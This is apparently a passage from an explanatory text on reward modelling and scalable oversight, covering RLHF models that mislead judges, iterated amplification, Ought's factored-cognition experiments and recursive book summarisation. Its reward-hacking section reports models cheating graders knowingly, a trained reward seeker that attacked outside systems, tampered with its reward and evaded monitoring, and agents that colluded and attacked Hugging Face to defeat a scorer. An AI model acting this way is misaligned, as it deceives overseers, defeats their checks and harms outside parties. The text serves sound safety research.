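The gold model cannot be wrong in this experiment, because its scores define what counts as good. The curves therefore measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues named this omission as the main limitation of their work. Their example of such a gap was the 2017 robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. A reward model that predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly would still have rewarded the false grasp.

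Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in language models. They chose two tasks on which they could check the answers:

- In question answering, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
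- In programming, a model wrote code to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of the programming language Python had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

The judges assessed 250 questions per task before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version of the model had produced an answer. They earned more for correct decisions.

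The researchers trained the question-answering model on two reward models. One had learned from people who had no time limit when judging answers to the same kind of question. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The researchers had too little human data to learn a reward for programming, so they instead gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose two because the students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

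| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judges | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

People approved more answers in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, the judges were wrong on 58.5 percent of two-option questions, more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

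The judges put at least as much effort into checking after training as before. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the answers had become harder to judge. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with selected quotations or invented statistics that the judges found convincing.

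As the programs became more tangled, the students relied more on running tests. Wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its error was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for true correctness. The answers improved, and the wrong ones fooled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone was not enough to cause the problem. The problem also did not require any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever people approve of, and a convincing mistake gets as much approval as a correct answer.

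The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges had limited time. More time or expertise might have reduced the effect, but the researchers did not test judges of different ability. The result for untimed feedback suggests that giving people more time to label the training data is not always enough.

### Why more comparisons do not correct a shared mistake

Random mistakes cancel out over many comparisons. If each judge has a 30 percent chance of picking the worse answer by accident, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons will still learn which answer is better. But if 70 percent of judges prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one because the error is hard to see, the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher, just as it learns the majority's preference when annotators want different things.

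If people judging two answers prefer the wrong one 70 percent of the time, 100 comparisons estimate that rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and 10,000 comparisons reduce the error to about 0.5. The extra comparisons give the reward model stronger evidence that the wrong answer is better.

Similar judges do not catch the problem when they check the finished policy either, because they make the same mistake. Wen and colleagues pointed out that developers usually notice reward hacking by looking through a few outputs, but that a convincing answer can fool them too. An automatic detector that examined the network's internal activity did little better than chance on the models in this study, although it had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

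### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Large language models often know what people want, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no information about its designers' wish for it to finish the race. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, looked for cheating in its own evaluations by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concluded that the models cheated despite being aware that this went against users' intentions.

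On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and adapts its behaviour to them. OpenAI reports that several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward at points during their training. This matters for reward modelling because such a model may behave well only where it expects the grader to notice.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model the size of the company's Opus models. They used 80 of the company's real training environments, all of which they knew to be open to reward hacking. The model learned to cheat in training and then did worse things in tests. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it attacked outside systems to obtain the answers, even after describing those systems as real. The same model never made an unauthorised attack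 before this training. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat.

The model appeared aligned when a test had no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the current task. They warned that ordinary behavioural tests would have revealed little of the problem.

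The experiment shows that frequent reward hacking in training can lead to reward tampering and other serious misbehaviour. The researchers chose environments with known flaws, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. They considered the result plausible for a training run in which the developer made no great effort to prevent reward hacking.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, and an automatic scorer decided which agents had succeeded. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages and looking for ways to get a passing score without doing the tasks. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

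OpenAI gave outside investigators access to the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, wrote in a summary with the same title (2026) that agents most often gave this reason in their reasoning for joining the attack, and that they wanted to use the information to trick the scorer or tamper with it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

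The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks legitimately. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check, so much of the agents' effort went into defeating a safeguard that did not exist.

These conclusions about motive come from an investigation in which three people spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

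During a developer's own tests, hundreds of agents tried to interfere with an automatic scorer, although nobody had designed the tests to tempt them. This incident does not fit the description Leike and colleagues gave in 2018, when they called the known examples of reward tampering somewhat contrived. However, the scorer was part of an evaluation, not a reward model learned from human feedback.

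Gaming and tampering may also be harder to separate than the agenda assumed. Qi and colleagues found that a model could learn to exploit faulty rewards in training and later become willing to tamper with its reward. They tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic reached a similarly cautious view after incidents involving its own models, and expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment as severe as those incidents showed. It has since added tests that directly check for the behaviour, including one task with no permitted solution, and has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage cheating.

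### Evidence for the remedies

Online feedback has the most direct support, from the Atari agents that exploited a reward model only for as long as nobody corrected it. Gao and colleagues also calculated what it might achieve for language models. If developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

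With α at 1, β at 0.5 and d at 7.4, a single round gives a final score of zero, while four rounds give about 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test. Fresh feedback also cannot correct a mistake that the judges keep making.

Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point helped less than the wide use of such penalties might suggest. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. That is useful if the developer knows where quality peaks, but the reward model's own score does not show this. The researchers cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

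Ensembles combine several reward models, on the theory that an answer that exploits an error in one is unlikely to exploit the same error in all of them. Christiano and colleagues averaged three in 2017. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips to compare by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random, and that the ensemble slowed the updates, so they used a single model. That result doesn't show how well ensembles resist overoptimisation. Reward models trained on the same judges' comparisons will also tend to share the judges' mistakes.

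Developers can also look for reward hacking during training. *Steering RL Training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares ways of using a monitor that flags suspicious samples. When the monitor was always right, penalising or excluding the flagged samples prevented reward hacking, and the resulting models did at least as well as one trained without a loophole to exploit. Less accurate monitors could still reduce reward hacking. But a monitor may miss a convincing wrong answer, just as a person can.

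Only better judgement removes the cause of that problem. In 2017, the white lines on the robot-hand image helped people judge it better. For the questions and programs, Wen and colleagues could use a reward for true correctness because careful readers and programmers had already worked out the answers. Where nobody has done so, people need help judging, and AI models can provide some of that help by breaking up a task or criticising an answer. Wen and colleagues noted that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

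## Iterated amplification: building a training signal from easier questions

A person who cannot judge the answer to a hard question may still be able to judge whether it follows from the answers to easier ones. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses this to train models on questions that no person could answer or check alone. The person divides the question, copies of the model answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes each copy a better assistant, so the person can answer harder questions in the next round.

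### A person with several copies of the model

Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the person, H, working with copies of the model, X. To answer a question, H asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, asks another, and so on for a fixed number of subquestions. H then writes an answer to the original question.

A person could not do this for every training example, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate the person's part of the work. Four processes run in parallel:

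1. H answers a sample of questions with the help of X, and a program records every subquestion and final answer that H writes.
2. H′ trains to predict these decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X trains by supervised learning to give the answers from step 3 directly.

H′ has much the same purpose as the reward model in the 2017 experiments, which extended a few thousand human comparisons to millions of steps of play. H′ only has to learn how to divide questions and combine answers, so the researchers expected it to need much less data than X. But it has to keep learning throughout training, because X's answers change and H′ must predict how the person would respond to the new ones.

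At first X answers at random, but the person can answer some questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by dividing them into ones that X has learned, and X learns these answers too. The person working with copies of X is always a little better than X alone, so X trains towards a target that improves as X does. To keep training stable, the copies that answer subquestions use X's parameters averaged over about the last 1,000 batches.

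The person doesn't need to see all the material a question concerns. They could divide a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document into questions about its parts, and copies of the model could divide these again until each question depended on a few isolated facts.

### Applying a permutation 13 times

One of the paper's test problems shows how answers at one level become training data for the next. A permutation σ sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, with no two going to the same place. The question is where a number x ends up after k applications, which mathematicians write as σᵏ(x). The rules for dividing it are

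σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To apply the permutation 13 times, for example, one can apply it 6 times, then 6 times more, then once. Take a permutation of the numbers 1 to 8 that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 7, and 7 back to 1. To find σ¹³(1):

1. Ask X where 1 ends up after 6 applications. The answer is 4.
2. Ask X where 4 ends up after 6 applications. The answer is 8.
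3. Look up where the permutation sends 8. The answer is 6.

The question "What is σ¹³(1)?" and the answer 6 then become a training example for X. The third step is what Christiano and colleagues call a primitive question, which gets a correct answer straight from the data. Facts about the permutation enter the combined answers only through primitive questions.

X learned to apply the permutation 6 times in the same way, from answers that combined two sets of 3 applications. Applying it 3 times takes only lookups, without help from X. Training therefore starts with 2 and 3 applications, and each range makes it possible to answer questions about the next: 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63.

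Each round divides a question only once. A program that divided every question all the way down to lookups would need one lookup for each application of the permutation, so 63 applications would take 63 lookups, as many as applying the permutation one step at a time. After training, X answers without dividing the question, and it may use a method quite unlike the one that produced its training data.

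Mistakes can accumulate from level to level. An answer about 13 applications is reliable only if both answers about 6 are correct. Suppose that X is right 99 percent of the time about 2 or 3 applications, that its mistakes are independent, and that it copies each new set of answers perfectly. The combined answers would be right 98 percent of the time at the next level and 85 percent for 32 to 63 applications. The researchers did observe a slight loss at each level. To limit these errors, the decomposition procedure returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

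### The five tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems with known answers. A fixed program took the person's place and used a rule the researchers had written to divide every question into easier ones.

| Task | Question | How the program divides it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications? | Apply half of them twice, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
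| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
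| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The networks and permutations had up to 64 elements. Training began with 8 elements and moved to larger problems whenever X predicted at least 85 percent of its training answers correctly.

Besides splitting a problem into smaller ones, some of the rules let X improve on its own guesses by comparing them with alternatives, even when it started with random guesses. For example, to find the first point on the shortest path from x to y, the program asked X that same question to get one candidate, then got a second by either asking X again or picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates were next to x, the program asked X how far each was from y and returned the closer one.

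X learned all five tasks with modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce each training answer first. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, which would be prohibitively expensive if an expert had to supply them. With iterated amplification, the program that stood in for the expert answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task. X still trained on a very large number of questions, but H′ and the copies of X generated the answers.

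These results show that training can be stable even when the target keeps changing and nobody supplies the correct answers. They don't show that people can divide questions of practical interest, because people didn't divide any of the questions in the experiments. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about this, or about whether a model could learn the messier divisions that real tasks require. They expected real tasks to need many more examples. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as being in its very early stages.

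The training questions must cover the subquestions that people will ask as well as the questions of interest. That was easy for permutations, where every subquestion has the same form. For a question about economic policy, the designers would have to work out which subquestions might come up and train X on them.

### Where the objective comes from

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero train in a loop similar to the one in iterated amplification. A search through possible moves finds better ones than the network would choose alone, and the network trains to predict the results of the search. The search has a fixed objective because the rules of the game define winning. Iterated amplification has no such objective and no reward function. What counts as a good answer depends on how the person divides questions and combines the subanswers.

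The paper's main example is the design of a transit system, which one person cannot judge alone. With iterated amplification, a person comparing two designs could ask copies of the model which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The copies could divide these questions further. To compare usefulness, they might estimate how many people would travel, how often the service would break down and which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. To compare costs, they might look up similar projects and work out how each design differs from them.

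Some of these subquestions are about facts, such as the cost of a similar railway, and others are about values, such as which risks are acceptable or how to weigh costs now against costs decades later. The person makes these value judgements when combining the answers, and X learns them along with the facts. Christiano and colleagues wanted the model to learn its goal as it became competent, so that nobody would have to write a reward function first and then train a capable agent to maximise it.

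Without an external standard, there is also nothing outside the process to expose a mistake. If nobody asks how each design would serve passengers in wheelchairs, the combined answers will ignore their needs and the model will learn to do the same.

The experiments trained X to imitate the combined answers. For many important applications, the researchers expected to use those answers to learn a reward function and then train X by reinforcement learning. Iterated amplification would provide the judgements for reward modelling when a person could not judge alone.

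### Whether several copies do better than one

The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues supported this assumption by pointing to human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They gave three reasons why copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel. They are trained only to answer the question they are given, so there are no office politics or conflicting incentives to manage. The collaboration can also be very inefficient and still work, since ten copies that do 10 percent better than one provide a useful training signal.

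In practice, the gain also has to be larger than the loss when X learns to imitate the combined answers. Suppose quality could be measured on a single scale and the team did 10 percent better than one copy. If the newly trained model reached only 90 percent of the team's quality, it would be 99 percent as good as one copy was before training.

Some tasks may not divide at all. Hubinger considered what the method would produce with unlimited data and a perfect learner. Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and it is in effect an enormous tree of people who answer questions by consulting one another. Such a tree might not reproduce flashes of intuitive insight. If advanced AI needs them for the hardest problems, a model trained to imitate the tree would be less useful than one trained by other methods. Hubinger added that the people who supply the training data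 must be able to divide complex tasks, which an arbitrary person without training cannot do.

### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, questioned whether such a system could become capable enough and whether it would remain aligned. He wrote the critique in March, seven months before the iterated amplification paper appeared, in response to Christiano's earlier descriptions of the idea. Christiano's replies appear alongside it.

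Christiano had described people who each work for one day and pass messages along, without anyone seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows only English sits in a room and follows written instructions for handling Chinese text. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside cannot use that understanding to order the food they like. Yudkowsky argued that well-meaning people could similarly carry out the steps of a harmful plan that none of them understood, because their good intentions would affect only what they could understand.

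As a test case, he imagined a series of workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. The only way he could see was for them to blindly run a more intelligent program. That program might have goals of its own, and if it were trying to win the workers' approval, he expected it to manipulate them.

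Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. He argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process. He accepted that the plan would fail if greater ability could come only from harmful optimisation, and thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided.

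The permutation task doesn't test this disagreement because a mathematical rule guarantees that correct parts give a correct whole. The program that combines the answers also works without using an overview of the problem, but it can rely on that rule, and transport planning has no equivalent.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the system could keep improving. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a point. Training another network to predict the result of a longer run would not get past that point, because nothing outside the system indicates which moves are better. Christiano conceded that amplification could do no better than a person thinking for as long as they liked, but he thought people given enough time would reach good enough answers.

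Their other main dispute was about imitation. Yudkowsky was most interested in the possibility that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, which would avoid the usual problems of reinforcement learning. But he thought perfect imitation was harder than superior performance, just as playing Go exactly like a particular master is harder than beating him. An imperfect imitation might do what people had checked for but also do something harmful. For example, a program could solve Rubik's cubes correctly while secretly transmitting mobile phone signals.

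Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He planned to have a more capable overseer examine each model's reasoning for harmful side effects, and to look for situations where the model was likely to behave badly. He considered both hard, unsolved problems, and wrote that if either were proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

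Christiano called Yudkowsky's objections "legitimate difficulties" but thought other approaches to alignment faced many of them too. Yudkowsky did not think the proposal worked in its current state, though he remained excited by the research and recommended funding it. To settle whether thinking can be divided, Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which the two expected different results and running the experiment.

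### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a non-profit that Christiano helped fund, studied what people could achieve when each of them saw only a small part of a problem, an approach it called factored cognition. Ought did not train a model on the combined answers, so its experiments tested only the assumption that work can be divided this way.

Ought (2018) ran the first trials of factored cognition with between 7 and 10 participants at a time, who mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished few questions in their one-hour sessions. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

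The extra time is not a strong objection in itself, because a trained model would no longer need to divide the question, but it does make training data expensive to collect.

Ought also tried a relay, in which each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, but solved only 4. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so dividing the work might not have caused the failures.

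In 2019, Ought switched from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that checking an answer is often easier than producing it and that dividing any interesting task required enormous trees of subquestions. Divided evaluation also defines a reward function, which a model can train on even if it cannot copy a person's work exactly.

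In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was honest while the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and whenever the experts gave different answers, another judge chose between their answers in the same way. The experts could not invent quotations.

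Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped participants would discover good strategies as they played, but most of those they found were too specific to the game. The trees of subquestions were still large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer.

Ought (2020) then tested much smaller arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if the estimates for every step were high enough.

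Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 percent. Rejecting every claim would have been 51 percent accurate. Arguments with one fewer layer reached 65 percent, a difference too small to show whether the extra layer helped.

The researchers chose the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the results. To reach 69 percent accuracy, they in effect took the most sceptical judge's estimate for each step and accepted the step if that estimate was above 23 percent. With a less extreme rule and a cut-off of 50 percent, accuracy fell to 59 percent. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the choice of rule made a large difference.

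Some of the mistakes show why evidence can be hard to divide. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers as well as the immature adults the reviewer meant. The evidence that they were adults was spread across the review, so the second expert could not fit it into a short quotation. In other cases, a long paragraph clearly praised a film although no single sentence did. Judges also overlooked missing evidence, which nobody could point out by quoting the review.

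Ought expected that rebuttals in the experts' own words and larger arguments would reduce these mistakes, but it had not tested either. The arguments in this experiment had at most two layers and averaged about four steps. They were far smaller than the trees that iterated amplification would need for a question about economic policy.

### Dividing questions with language models

Language models later made it possible to test decomposition without large groups of people. In 2019, Ought used GPT-2 to break down questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system searched Google for the answer to each part, combined the results, and answered about 30 percent of such questions correctly. EleutherAI, a research group, found that working in parts let GPT-3 do arithmetic tasks it otherwise failed.

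Decomposition has since become a common way to get better answers from language models. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that split a problem into simpler ones and, if necessary, split those again. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write subquestions that guide another model's reasoning.

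The results of these methods support the assumption that dividing a question can help a model answer it. But the web questions and arithmetic tasks had known answers, so researchers could easily tell whether decomposition had helped. Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification for tasks whose answers nobody could check in this way.

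## Recursive reward modelling and its trial on whole books

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in their 2018 agenda as a way to help a person judge work that is too hard to judge alone. Agents that people have already trained by reward modelling on easier tasks assist with the judging. Iterated amplification is similar, but it helps a person answer hard questions rather than judge work.

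### A sequence of agents

The procedure builds up one agent at a time:

1. People judge agent 1's work unaided, and agent 1 trains on their feedback by ordinary reward modelling.
2. Agent 1 helps people judge agent 2's work, and agent 2 trains on the feedback they give with this help.
3. Agent 2 helps people judge agent 3's work, and so on.

An agent could help the user judge a new agent's work by finding background information, summarising large amounts of data, interpreting the new agent's network or solving a part of the problem that the user has split off. Helping to judge the work is a different task from doing it.

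Leike and colleagues used the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Without help, a person would have to read a whole novel to give a single judgement. Assistants could instead give the person

- a summary of the plot;
- a check of the spelling and grammar;
- a summary of how the characters develop;
- an assessment of how well the prose flows.

The person uses these reports to judge the novel, and the author agent trains on that judgement. Each report is easier to produce than a novel because it is much shorter and covers only one aspect of the book. Most educated people could write one, so people can also train the assistants by reward modelling. But someone comparing two plot summaries still has to know what happens in the novel, so training the plot assistant may require further assistants.

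In another of their examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, while a second agent checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper is clear, new and accurate about its results. They also compared the scheme to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people directly below them, with help from other teams. The user would give feedback at every level, from individual employees to the chief executive.

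As the sequence gets longer, the user does a smaller share of the judging and leaves more of the details to agents they have come to trust. Leike and colleagues thought it might be better in practice to train all the agents together, so that each one practises on the kind of work it will have to assess. The agents could be copies of one network in different roles.

### Judging results without modelling the reasoning

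Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling where the 2018 experiments used imitation of combined answers. People judge the outcome, and nobody has to model how an expert would have reached it.

They illustrated the imitation approach with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long shops and households store them. If 6 million people each ate one a year and each pineapple was stored for a fiftieth of a year, the answer would be 120,000. A model that imitates the expert learns to ask these questions and multiply the answers. With recursive reward modelling, the user only judges which of two estimates is better, perhaps after an assistant has looked up Denmark's pineapple imports. The agent can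 use any method that produces good estimates.

This freedom could let the agent find better methods than the expert's, but it makes the agent harder to understand. Leike and colleagues expected imitation of expert reasoning to produce more interpretable and trustworthy agents, but thought it might not be economically competitive. Users of recursive reward modelling can still give feedback on an agent's reasoning if they can follow it. They still have to break the judgement into parts, but the agent decides how to divide the task.

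### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues suggested an argument, similar to a proof by induction, that each agent in a sequence will be aligned. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true of the number 1, and that if it is true of any whole number, it is also true of the next, so it is true of every whole number from 1 upwards. In their argument, the first agent is aligned because people can judge its work themselves. If any agent in the sequence is aligned, people can use its help to judge the next agent correctly, so the next agent will be aligned too.

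The argument assumes that reward modelling produces an aligned agent whenever the feedback is good. Even with good feedback, reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation could produce a misaligned agent at any level of the recursion. The argument also depends on three conditions specific to the recursion.

Recursive reward modelling requires that helping to judge a task be simpler than doing it. If checking a novel's plot for contradictions took an agent as capable as the novel's author, no earlier agent in the sequence could help. This condition rests on the agenda's assumption that judging results is usually easier than producing them.

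Together, the assistants must also cover every aspect of the judgement. If none of them checks whether the novel copies passages from other books, the author agent may learn to copy, because copying does not reduce its reward. Leike and colleagues proposed having one agent suggest how to divide the judgement and another look for aspects it misses. People could also assess a division by its real-world results. But two agents with similar training may overlook the same aspect, and results can take years to appear.

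The last condition is that errors must not grow from one agent to the next. Leike and colleagues left open whether they would, and hoped that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could keep them small. A toy model with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Let eₖ be the share of judgements that people get wrong when they train agent k. Each level inherits a times the error of the level before and adds 0.02 of its own:

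eₖ = a × eₖ₋₁ + 0.02

With an error of 0.02 at the first level, the model gives these values:

| Level | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.519 |

When a is 0.5, the error settles at 0.04 however long the sequence becomes. When a is 1.2, the error passes 0.5 by the tenth level. At an error of 0.5, a person choosing between two results does no better than a coin toss. The errors in all three columns are similar for the first few levels, so a short trial could easily miss the difference. The value of a is fixed in the model, but it might rise as the tasks get harder.

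An agent can be nearly aligned, and small misalignments may add up when the step is repeated ten times. An ordinary proof by induction doesn't have this problem, because a statement about a number is either true or false.

### There is an x such that for every y

Leike and colleagues used an analogy with logic to suggest how wide a range of tasks the recursion could cover. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes a result x and the user checks it. This resembles the statement ∃x φ(x), which means "there is an x such that φ(x) is true", with φ standing for the user's check. With one assistant, the statement becomes

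∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x such that for every y, φ(x, y) is true". Agent 2 proposes x, agent 1 responds with y, and the user evaluates x with the help of y.

Suppose x is a design for a bridge with 20 sections, and y is an arrangement of lorries in which each section is either full or empty. There are 2²⁰ arrangements, or just over a million, which is too many for the user to check. But agent 1 can search for the arrangement that puts the most strain on the bridge. If the bridge withstands that arrangement, it withstands them all, so the user needs to check only one. If agent 1 misses the worst arrangement, the user may approve an unsafe bridge.

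Each further agent adds another quantifier (∃ or ∀). Leike and colleagues noted that mathematicians can write essentially every formal statement they care about with finitely many alternating quantifiers, and took this as a sign that recursive reward modelling could cover a very general range of tasks.

The analogy comes from a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei on debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides who won. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the problem, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes extremely long.

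These results show that a weak checker can in principle settle very hard questions if strong agents choose what it checks, but not that a person is such a checker. In the theory, φ has an exact meaning and the judge always evaluates it correctly, whereas a reader deciding whether a novel is good may be tired, inconsistent or easily persuaded. The analogy also fits better when the assistant searches for flaws than when it summarises a plot.

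The theory also assumes that the agents find the best possible x and y, while real agents do whatever their training has reinforced. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, and calls it tempting to conclude from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models that solve such problems.

### Summarising a book in stages

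The largest test of these ideas came from OpenAI, in a project that Leike and Christiano managed. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to summarise whole books. Most of the training books were fiction, and they averaged over 100,000 words. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so they worked in stages:

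1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives about 200 passages for an average book. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result. An average book has about 20 of these section summaries.
3. The program joins up to eight section summaries at a time for the model to summarise, and repeats this until a single summary covers the whole book.

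The model also received earlier summaries from the same level, so that it had some record of the story so far.

The researchers trained one model to write the summaries at every level. They used OpenAI's earlier method for summarising Reddit posts, training the model first on summaries that labellers wrote and then on labellers' comparisons of the model's own summaries. They began with passages from the start of each book and moved up a level once the summaries at the current level looked reasonable.

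When labellers judged a section summary, they read the passage summaries beneath it rather than the book. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents this as a way for models to help people evaluate other model outputs. Wu and colleagues wrote that the project counts as a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones.

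### Ratings and labour saved

Wu and colleagues tested the models on the 40 books published in 2020 that were most popular on Goodreads, none of which were in the models' training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent. Human summaries averaged about 6, so the model occasionally matched them, but its summaries were much worse on average.

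The larger model did clearly better with reinforcement learning on comparisons than with imitation alone. On single passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons beat one trained to imitate 20,000 written summaries, even though labellers took only about a third as long to make a comparison as to write a summary.

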